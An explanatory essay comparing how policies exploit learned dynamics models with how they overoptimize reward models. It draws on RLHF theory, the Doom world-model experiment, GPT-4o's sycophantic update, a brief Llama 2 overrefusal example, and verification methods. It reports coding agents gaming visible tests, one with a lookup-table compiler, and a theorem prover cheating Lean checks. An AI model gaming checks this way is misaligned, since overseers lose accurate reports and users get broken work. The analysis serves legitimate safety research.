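# Where the analogy between dynamics-model exploitation and reward-model overoptimization breaks down

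## Two learned models and how a policy exploits each

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Trial and error in the real world can be slow or expensive, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write the reward as a formula. Engineers deal with both problems by training models. A *dynamics model*, or world model, predicts what happens next when the system acts, so the system can practice without acting in the real environment. A *reward model* scores the system's behavior, so a person doesn't have to judge every attempt.

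Dynamics models and reward models both learn from limited data, and both are wrong in places. Training a policy against either one tends to push it toward the errors that raise its score. In *dynamics-model exploitation*, the policy does well in the model because of the model's errors, and worse in the real environment. In *reward-model overoptimization*, further training raises the score while the quality the score is meant to measure stalls or falls. The two failures look alike, and researchers have applied explanations and remedies from one to the other since at least 2023.

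### The common vocabulary

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces the standard terms with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a *state* $s_t$, which is the room's temperature, and the thermostat takes an *action* $a_t$, which sets the heater to on or off. The *policy* $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A good policy turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The *dynamics* $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The *reward* $r(s_t, a_t)$ is a number that is high when the room is near its target temperature.

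The policy's job is to maximize the expected *discounted return*,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for 37% of an immediate one. The *effective horizon*, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is then 100 steps, a rough measure of how many steps ahead matter.

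*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) writes the same quantity as a sum over states and actions, $J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$, where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. In this form, a learned dynamics model determines the visits $F^{\pi}$, and a learned reward model supplies the values $r$.

The training loops are less alike than the formula makes them look. In model-based reinforcement learning, engineers record transitions from the real environment, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. They then fit the dynamics model to these records, usually by maximizing the probability it assigns to the observed next states. The policy can then train on *imagined rollouts*, sequences of states that the model generates in place of the environment. Afterwards, engineers run the policy in the real environment,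 where they can measure the reward it earns.

Reward models are best known for their use in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the method used to train chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Here the state is a prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the episode ends once the reward model gives that answer a single score. In the standard setup the answer does not determine the next prompt, so there is no transition to predict, and $\gamma$ is 1. Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit. Lambert notes that multi-turn conversations can reintroduce a longer horizon.

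### Turning comparisons into a score

People find it hard to put a number on an answer and easier to say which of two is better. The data for a reward model therefore usually consist of pairs: one answer that a person chose and one that the person rejected. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ gives

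$$P(i \succ j)=\sigma(r_i-r_j), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points 88%. To fit a reward model $r_\theta$, engineers look for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices most probable, which, as Lambert shows step by step, amounts to minimizing the average of

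$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

over all the pairs, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the model puts the chosen answer one point ahead, the loss is 0.31; if it puts it one point behind, the loss is 1.31. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding five points to every score changes nothing. For InstructGPT, whose recipe became the early standard, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts with compared answers at this stage and 31,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning that followed.

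The policy in RLHF starts out as a competent language model, and too much training against the reward model can ruin it. Engineers therefore keep track of how far it has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Their usual measure is the *KL divergence*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

One estimates the KL divergence by sampling answers from the trained policy and averaging the log ratio of each answer's probability under that policy to its probability under the starting policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the starting policy gives two answers a 50% probability each and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Lambert points out that this is not a true distance,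 although practitioners talk as if it were. It becomes large when the trained policy favors answers that the starting policy almost never gave. Most RLHF systems subtract a multiple of it from the reward as a penalty.

### A game agent inside its own simulator

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) report an early case of dynamics-model exploitation. They trained an agent for a scene from the video game Doom entirely inside a learned model of the game. The agent stands in a room while monsters on the far side shoot fireballs at it. Its reward is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved if it averages more than 750 steps over 100 runs.

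Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 rounds of random play. One neural network learned to compress each video frame into a short list of numbers. A second network, which served as the simulator, learned to predict the probabilities of the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die in it. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a very small controller inside the simulator, trying many parameter settings and breeding new ones from those that kept the agent alive longest. The controller had 1,088 parameters in the longer version of the work, *World Models* (2018). The researchers put it into the real game only after this training.

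In Ha and Schmidhuber's first trials, the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some rounds. When a fireball began to form, the controller made it vanish by moving. Moving has neither effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the simulator's *temperature*, a setting that makes its predictions more or less random, and trained a controller at each temperature.

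| Temperature | Steps survived in the simulator | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller scored nearly perfectly in the simulator but no better than random play in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the real game, and the controller passed the threshold comfortably.

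The top row is not clear evidence of exploitation. *World Models* reports that at a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, because the predictions stay stuck in a pattern where no fireball forms. A controller trained at that temperature has nothing to dodge, so lack of practice is enough to explain its failure. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation because the controller's own movements caused the error.

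Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why such policies are easy to find. The controller received the simulator's internal memory as an input, like a player who can read the game engine's memory as well as see the screen. Optimization also led the controller into states unlike those in the recordings, where the simulator's predictions were worst.

The reward in this experiment matched what the researchers wanted, which was survival. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising AI behavior, therefore classifies the case under flawed environments rather than flawed objectives.

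With a reward model, the error is in the objective. As training continues, the reward model's score keeps rising, while the quality people would see in the answers rises at first, levels off and then often falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured these curves in 2023 using a *gold reward model*, a larger model whose scores replace human judgments as the measure of true quality.

Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes a case from a deployed product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Part of the reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and during training these ratings outweighed the rest of the reward. Offline tests looked good, and users in trials preferred the new version. Some expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could confirm this.

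### The case for treating them as one problem

In both settings an optimizer searches for the policy with the highest value of some learned quantity. Some policies score high because they are good and others because the model overestimates their value, and the search cannot distinguish the two. This is a form of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, and the popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the law to reward models, where the measure is the score. It applies equally well to dynamics models if the measure is the predicted return.

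Goodhart's law is a tendency, though, and its strength depends on the errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) presents results in which the outcome depends on how common very large errors are relative to very high true quality. When very high quality is more common, choosing the highest scores keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, further optimization first stops helping and then does harm. This reasoning applies to any proxy, which supports the analogy. However, it does not show that errors in dynamics models and reward models are distributed in the same way, and findings about how far one can safely optimize depend on that distribution.

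Accounts of where the errors lie also partly agree. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that strong optimization moves a policy into regions thinly covered by the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Ha and Schmidhuber explain the Doom result in almost the same way. Lambert instead sees a problem of measurement, not generalization, because a reward model's score can hold up on fresh data while users grow less satisfied, whereas an overfitted model does worse on fresh data from the same task. The two accounts can both be true of the same reward model, but only the first gives a reason to expect that more data from the thinly covered regions would fix the problem.

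Whether a flaw lies in the environment or the reward is partly a matter of choice. Dharna and colleagues describe agents for the strategy game StarCraft II that earned reward by leaving the area where they had control, which made the game's built-in AI take over and fight for them. The researchers fixed the environment. Dharna and colleagues write that the same behavior would have counted as reward hacking if the researchers had penalized the handover instead.

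The most explicit attempt to carry an idea between the two fields concerns *objective mismatch*. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term for a problem with dynamics models: engineers train them to predict the next step accurately, then use them to earn reward, assuming that better predictions bring more reward. The paper tested this assumption on 1,000 models of cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The correlation between accuracy and reward was 0.59 when accuracy was measured on expert runs, but −0.06 when it was measured across the whole range of states. The researchers also altered the last layer of one model, about 1% of its parameters, to make the controller fail. Reward fell from 176 to 98 while accuracy slightly improved. This deliberate attack shows that a model can predict accurately and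 still control poorly, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model.

Lambert and Calandra (2023) extended the argument to RLHF in *The Alignment Ceiling*. Engineers fit a reward model to recorded human choices, and it typically agrees with at most 60 to 75% of the choices held back for testing. They then use its score to measure how good the policy is, though nobody has proved that the two are correlated. One of the paper's examples is Meta's chat model Llama 2, which refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. Lambert and Calandra argue that reward models overvalue cautious phrases and that the optimizer exploits this. In a later lecture, Lambert attributed such refusals mostly to developers' caution at the time, which weakens the example. *The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper and reports no experiments of its own.

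Lambert and Calandra also describe where the parallel fails. RLHF has no environment in the usual sense, since prompts come from a dataset and the reward model replaces the environment's reward. Model-based reinforcement learning has two decoupled parts, the dynamics model and the policy. RLHF has a third part, separate from its reward model and policy, which is the set of evaluations engineers use to judge the finished system. Those evaluations may themselves measure the wrong thing, whereas nobody disputes the final score on cartpole. Lambert and Calandra still recommend trying techniques from model-based reinforcement learning on reward models, such as better-calibrated probabilities, but they warn that many of its solutions "will not apply directly" because that field has a true reward from the environment.

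If a robotics team reports that a safeguard kept its policy from exploiting a dynamics model, whether a team training against a reward model can rely on that report depends on why the safeguard worked. It may have needed a real environment in which the model's errors would show up, a single right answer for the model to approach, or a task short enough that errors had no time to build up. The second team has to check whether its own setup meets the same condition, and so does a robotics team that wants to rely on a result about reward models. Mathematical similarity between the two failures is not enough. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines them in matching terms but shows that a central proof about reward functions fails for dynamics models.

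## Finding what can show each model to be wrong

To catch a learned model's errors, engineers have to compare it with something outside the model. They can check a dynamics model by acting and seeing what happens, but to check a reward model they have to ask people. A single check takes about the same time for either model, and the two kinds of check differ more in how much engineers learn from them.

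### Checking a dynamics model

Suppose the thermostat's room is at 68.0°F and the dynamics model predicts 68.6°F after five minutes of heating. Running the heater for five minutes and reading the thermometer tests the prediction. If the thermometer shows 68.1°F, the prediction was half a degree too high, and the reading can go directly into the model's training data.

A policy usually exploits a dynamics model over many steps, so engineers also compare whole runs. They measure how often the policy succeeds in the model and in the real environment. *PlayWorld* (2026) tested its world model for robot manipulation by running each policy 20 times on a real robot and 50 times in the model. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.88.

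Physical trials can be quick. In *RoboDojo* (2026), a robot completed 180 trials of 18 tasks in 202 minutes, a little over a minute per trial including scene resets. The setup in *AutoEval* (2025) resets the scene and scores trials automatically, so a person needs only a minute or two to review 50 trials and correct the mistakes. Large comparisons still need many trials. *RoboArena* (2025) needed 4,284 evaluations for its reference ranking of seven robot policies. Some equipment also has to settle between trials. In the flow experiments of *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025), 4,920 one-minute episodes took 164 hours, half of which was spent waiting.

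A robot's measured success rate varies by chance. If its true rate is 50%, the rate measured over 30 trials has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Chance could therefore easily produce a 5-point gap between the model's predicted success rate and the measured one, but a 30-point gap is hard to explain that way. Running four times as many trials halves the standard deviation.

### Checking a reward model

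To test a reward model, engineers have the current policy write two answers to each prompt in a set and record the reward model's scores. People then choose the better answer in each pair without seeing the scores. The result is the share of pairs in which the reward model gave the higher score to the answer people chose.

Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. A team of fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a judgment took just under a minute on average, and having people explain their reasons took about five times as long again. Long answers to hard questions take longer to compare, and annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed about seven minutes (419 seconds) to choose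 between two.

People are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants saw the same pairs of answers again after three days. Across 75 comparisons, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

Agreement between people is similar. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. The kappa statistic, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 overall, 0.50 for law and regulation, and 0.35 for the arts.

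A model trained on these labels could exceed 71.4% accuracy, which the paper treats as a practical upper bound. Suppose each expert independently picks the better report 83% of the time. Two experts then agree on about 72% of pairs ($0.83^2+0.17^2$), but a model that always picked the better report would match each expert 83% of the time. Low agreement therefore doesn't rule out a good reward model, but it does make a bad one harder to detect. A dynamics model that disagrees with the thermometer is almost certainly wrong, whereas a reward model that disagrees with one annotator may be right. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), even though researchers built some outputs to be better than others, annotators preferred the better ones in only 66.9% of comparisons.

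| | Dynamics model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | The observed next state, or success in real runs | People's choices between the same outputs |
| Time per check | About 1 minute per robot trial (*RoboDojo*) | About 1 minute per judgment (*PERSONAJUDGE*), 7 minutes for long answers |
| Main cost | Robot and staff time | $0.10–$0.70 per pair (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) |
| Noise | About 9 points in a success rate from 30 trials | The same person repeats a choice 68% of the time (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) |
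| Agreement between observers | Rarely a problem with an instrument | 71% between two experts |

More data reduces the noise in both columns. As trials accumulate, the measured success rate approaches the robot's true success rate. Adding annotators makes the vote a better estimate of what most annotators prefer, but that may not be what the engineers wanted.

### What each failure looks like

A policy that has exploited a dynamics model falls short when it runs for real. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, give an example from robot manipulation, where the world model generates video of the arm closing around an object and lifting it, while the real arm, given the same actions, fails to grasp it. The training curves have the same pattern. The success rate in the world model kept improving, while the rate in the evaluation environment lagged behind. (For the curves, that environment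 was LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator. The researchers also ran 30 trials per task on physical arms.)

The shortfall doesn't show which model is at fault. WoVR has a learned reward as well as learned dynamics, because a small classifier labels the generated frames as success or failure. If imagined success exceeds real success, the video model may be generating false frames, or the classifier may be labeling failures as successes. Engineers can test the classifier on frames from the real run. If it correctly labels a failure there, the video model is more likely at fault.

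With a reward model, the policy may behave in deployment exactly as it did in training and win the same approval. This happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's account of its review process, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's document on how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal from users' ratings, changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

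OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. This account is more cautious than Lambert's, in which the ratings outweighed everything else. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned past ratings into scores for new answers. The usual way is to use a learned model, so this is probably a case of reward-model overoptimization, but OpenAI published no training curves that would confirm it.

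In review, the update did well in offline evaluations and in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, where some experts were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The company weighed the testers' sense that something was off against the users' approval and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

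By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Like a robot trial, the A/B test was a real run, since real users talked with the new version. It failed to expose the problem because it measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. The update looks like a failure only against some other standard, such as the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. A longer measurement might also have caught the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. More careful human checking wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a policy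 trained on human approval can become better at convincing people of wrong answers.

### When nobody can run the real check

Checking a dynamics model against reality may be impossible, dangerous or too late in practice, though researchers often say its errors can be checked this way. In offline reinforcement learning, engineers have a fixed set of recorded transitions and can't collect more during training. Errors in situations the recordings don't cover can then stay hidden until deployment. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) add in *RENEW* that data from near-accidents is hard to collect for self-driving cars, and that some economic events are too rare to supply much data.

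Their example of the consequences is a Cruise robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped under the car and drove on, dragging the person. They cite this as exploitation, but nothing in their account suggests that training had steered the car toward the error. The case does show that a real-world check may expose a model's error only after the harm is done.

Ordinary testing is also poor at detecting rare failures. A policy that fails in one run out of ten has a 4% chance of passing 30 trials in a row. Establishing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At the pace of *RoboDojo*, a robot would need 23 days of nonstop work to complete them, and the results wouldn't cover conditions that the testers left out.

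Many robotics teams now save time by testing policies in a second learned model. *RoboWorld* (2026) reproduced the RoboArena benchmark for eight policies in 100 GPU-hours, and its results had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard. A correlation shows whether a simulator ranks policies correctly, but not whether it overestimates their success rates, because adding ten points to every policy's rate leaves the correlation unchanged.

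World models are often too optimistic. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tended to make tasks look easier than they were on the real robot. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline world models' predicted success rates followed the line $y=0.919x+0.087$, where $x$ is the true rate. They would predict 91% success for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, but 18% for one that succeeds 10% of the time. The error came from failed grasps that the models showed as successful. *WorldFailBench* (2026) reports a related weakness. It selected pairs of similar situations in which a policy succeeded much less often in one than in the other. In one group of tests, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the drop.

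These studies mostly used policies that had not trained inside the simulators, so the optimism isn't exploitation. A policy that did train there could earn reward from every grasp that the simulator wrongly completes, and a second simulator with the same weakness might not reveal the error. A team that relies on a second simulator is checking one learned model with another, as RLHF researchers do when they use a gold reward model in place of people.

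### Four kinds of check

Engineers cannot always measure dynamics errors, but they can measure some kinds of reward, such as whether a program passes a test. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used hidden tests to check whether coding agents had built working software. The table separates the kind of model from the way engineers check it.

| | Measured | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| **Dynamics** | A real robot arm attempts a grasp that succeeded in the world model (Jiang and colleagues) | A judge picks the more realistic of two imagined moves in a maze (Bhamidipaty and colleagues) |
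| **Reward** | Hidden tests run a program that a coding agent wrote (Zhao and colleagues) | Users rate GPT-4o's answers, and expert testers describe how the model feels (OpenAI) |

If the difference between the two settings came entirely from dynamics usually being measured and reward usually being judged, only the columns would differ. The two less familiar cells, judged dynamics and measured reward, test this.

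### Judging whether a prediction is realistic

Bhamidipaty and colleagues start from the observation that people easily spot impossible events, such as an object passing through a wall, even when they couldn't demonstrate the correct behavior themselves. Their method trains a dynamics model on comparisons, with the Bradley–Terry formula that RLHF uses. In place of a reward score, it uses the log-probability that the dynamics model gives to a segment of behavior $\tau$:

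$$\ell_\theta(\tau)=\sum_t \log \hat{p}_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t), \qquad P(\tau^0\succ\tau^1)=\sigma\big(\ell_\theta(\tau^0)-\ell_\theta(\tau^1)\big).$$

When a judge calls $\tau^0$ more realistic, training makes its transitions more probable relative to those in $\tau^1$.

The wording of the question can affect whether a person catches the model's error. In one of their examples, an imagined route reaches the exit of a maze in three steps by going through a wall, while another takes seven steps to go around it. Someone asked which route does the task better may choose the shortcut and reinforce the error, but would reject it if asked which route is more realistic.

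Comparisons carry much less information than observations. In small grid-based games, the model needed about 1 million comparisons to reach errors comparable to those of a model trained on 1,000 observed transitions. This equivalence is only approximate, since on a sliding-tile puzzle the comparison-trained model was far more accurate, with an error of 0.01 against 0.66 for the transition-trained model. At the prices paid for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a million human labels would cost between $100,000 and $700,000.

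RENEW reduces the number of labels by collecting them where the model is most likely to be wrong. It trains three copies of the dynamics model and more often picks starting states where their predictions disagree. From each chosen state it samples several possible next states, and the judge picks the most plausible. It then retrains the models and measures their disagreement again. In the main repair experiment, the researchers first trained each copy on 500 recorded transitions from a maze, then added 1,600 comparisons chosen either by disagreement or at random. The table gives the percentage of transitions that the model predicted correctly.

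| Maze size | Before | Random comparisons | Targeted comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10×10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15×15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20×20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

Targeting helped at every maze size, although the confidence intervals overlap in the two larger mazes. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 random comparisons made the original model worse, while the same number of targeted ones improved it. However, on two simple control tasks with continuous states, random comparisons did better when each query offered two candidates.

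The labels in these experiments came from a synthetic oracle, not from people. The oracle, a program with access to the true dynamics, chose the prediction in each pair that was closer to the correct next state. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe training under such an oracle as a diluted form of supervised learning. The results show that comparisons can repair a dynamics model if the judge is always right, but not whether they can if judges contradict themselves a third of the time. People may judge predictions about walls more reliably than they judge research reports. The paper cites a benchmark with 67,000 human annotations as evidence that people judge physical violations reliably, but it leaves testing with human labels to future work. The repair experiment measured prediction accuracy and uncertainty but did not check whether a policy trained in the repaired maze still exploited it.

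Having judges label dynamics raises several of the same problems as having them label reward. Each label carries little information, and a judge's answer can depend on the wording of the question. But when two judges disagree about whether an object can pass through a wall, there is a fact that settles the disagreement, and anyone who gains access to the environment can check it.

### Measuring reward with tests and proofs

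For some tasks, engineers can replace human judgment with an automatic check, such as a suite of unit tests or a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Such a check isn't a reward model, because nobody trained it. It can serve directly as the reward, which is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or it can show that a learned reward model has scored an answer wrongly.

Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features in the ways the written specification required. If the agents had built what the specification described, they should have passed both sets.

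All the agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests but often much lower on the hidden ones. With the agent Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The agents used models from late 2025 and early 2026, such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, and stronger models tended to have smaller gaps.

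In the most extreme case, an agent building a compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure discarded it because its visible score was lower.

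Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, an agent built features separately and they failed to work together. One database program scored 100% on visible tests and 35% on hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, but some of it may be due to lack of skill. When they added visible tests for combined features, the database gap fell from 35 points to 9, while the compiler gap rose by 25.

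Proof checkers are stricter than unit tests, but policies have found ways around them too. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a small program, the kernel, can check line by line. While training *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a theorem-proving model from the Chinese company Meituan, engineers saw the success rate jump around the 80th training step because the policy had found ways to cheat. The reward required only that the file pass Lean's check and that the target theorem stay unchanged, so the policy could cheat by editing anything around the theorem, including custom commands and helper definitions.

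The engineers wrote a stricter checker that tested for these tricks and applied it to proofs of 1,024 training problems. The cheating model passed the basic check on 97.9% of them but the stricter one on only 27.9%. They then fixed the reward and resumed training from step 80. The new model passed the basic check less often, at 69.8%, but the stricter one more often, at 48.7%. Because the stricter checker defines what counts as a valid proof here, a proof that uses a trick it doesn't test for would still count as a success.

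Lean has also had bugs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to a fault that let them pass without ordinary verification. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) records several errors in Lean's kernel that AI systems helped to find. Lean's developers have fixed all of these. They could do so because everyone accepts that a checker is broken if it can prove a false statement. OpenAI's testers had no comparable way to prove that GPT-4o was too flattering.

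An accurate check can still miss part of what matters. Wang and colleagues point out that rewarding only the right final answer gives the same reward to sound reasoning, a lucky guess and an invented explanation. Similarly, a laboratory assay may measure precisely how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, but a molecule that binds well may still do nothing for a patient.

### How much depends on measurement

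Most of the practical differences in checking a model depend on whether the check uses measurement or human judgment. Measurements are easier to repeat, and two teams that run the same test can expect similar results. Human judgments require many labels and leave more room for disagreement. This is true for both dynamics models and reward models, so a robotics team that relies on people to judge whether predictions look realistic should expect some of the difficulties of RLHF.

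Measurement doesn't remove the difference between dynamics and reward, though. A perfect dynamics model would behave exactly like the environment, so a policy would have no prediction errors to exploit. A perfect reward model would give the same score as the test or the annotator, but a policy could still exploit whatever that score leaves out. The lookup-table compiler is close to this case. The agent trained on the real results of the visible tests, with no learned reward model, and still produced a useless program.

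The same is true of digital services. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* notes that software agents can often learn in the same system where they will operate, so "the sim is real". This leaves no gap between simulator and reality to detect, but the post still expects exploitation because the reward leaves out many of the system's effects. It adds that feedback arrives faster than in the physical world, which gives a policy more chances to find an exploit.

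Real trials can test a dynamics model only on what engineers observe. If the recorded state leaves out something important, such as a person under a car, the model's predictions can match every reading and still be dangerously incomplete.

Teams in both fields can test a finished policy against something that played no part in its training, such as real trials for a robot or hidden tests for a coding agent. If a policy performs as its dynamics model predicted in trials that cover the conditions it will meet, it is reasonable to conclude that the policy has not exploited the model. Drawing the same conclusion about a reward model also requires a test that measures the actual goal, and the approval of GPT-4o's test users did not measure it.

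## Asking whether the model has one right answer to approach

Repeatedly correcting a model helps only if the corrections move it toward the right answer. They usually do for a dynamics model, because with enough suitable data it approaches the environment's real behavior. A reward model also converges as human choices accumulate, but it may converge to a reward function that nobody wanted.

### What a dynamics model converges to

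Suppose the thermostat's records contain many examples of every action in every state. To fit the dynamics model $\hat p$, engineers minimize the average of $-\log \hat p(s'\mid s,a)$ over the observed next states $s'$. With more and more data, this average for a given state and action approaches

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[-\log \hat p(s'\mid s,a)\big]=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p),$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of next states. The entropy $H(p)$ measures the environment's own randomness, which no model can remove. The KL divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones, so the loss has a single lowest point, the true dynamics. Two teams could use different networks and different policies to collect data and still arrive at the same predictions, as long as both networks can represent the true dynamics and training finds the best fit.

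Hidden state weakens this guarantee. Suppose the room has a window, but the records contain only the temperature. Five minutes of heating raises the temperature by 0.6°F if the window is closed and lowers it by 0.2°F if the window is open. If the window was open in a quarter of the recordings, the model will predict an average rise of 0.4°F. More recordings of the same kind will only make its estimate of that average more precise. A new policy can also make the old average wrong. If people open the window when the room gets stuffy, the window will be open more often under a policy that heats for longer.

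Engineers can give the model recent temperatures as well as the current one, since a room that stays cold despite heating probably has an open window. This may not be enough if whoever chose the recorded actions knew something the records leave out. If a person mostly turned the heater on after seeing the window open, the heater will look weak however much data there is. A window sensor would solve the problem. Switching the heater on at random would also help, because the choice to heat would no longer depend on the window. Both remedies work only if there is a fact about whether the window was open.

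### What comparisons can pin down

Under ideal conditions, a reward model has a right answer too. If a single judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, enough repeated comparisons determine the differences in score between all the answers to a prompt. Identifying the best answer requires only those differences.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same question for tasks with many steps. A reward function is only *partially identifiable* if even unlimited data could not distinguish it from some other reward functions. This ambiguity is harmless when all the candidates lead to the same result, such as the same optimal policy.

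One harmless kind is *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward at each step, for any function $\Phi$ of the state. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, except for one that depends on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that if judges compare whole runs and their errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons determine the reward except for a form of potential shaping and the rewards for transitions that can never occur.

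The judge's errors are useful because their frequency shows how far apart two outcomes are in value. A judge who never erred would reveal only the order. Suppose the best outcome is worth 10, the worst 0, and the middle one either 9 or 1. The order is the same either way, but a policy may have to choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so it is the right choice only if the middle outcome is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues point out that the favorable result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors, which real people are unlikely to follow perfectly.

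Engineers can also infer rewards from demonstrations of good behavior, but a change in the dynamics can then turn harmless ambiguity into a serious error. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or Y with equal probability during training. Rewards of 1 and 1 average to 1, and so do rewards of 10 and −8, so both pairs explain the same behavior. If X happens 90% of the time in deployment, the action is worth 1 under the first pair and 8.2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the next state, the learned reward for an action could have any average wherever the two environments' dynamics differ. A team that infers rewards inside an inaccurate simulator may therefore get a faulty reward model as well.

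### Telling a preference from a mistake

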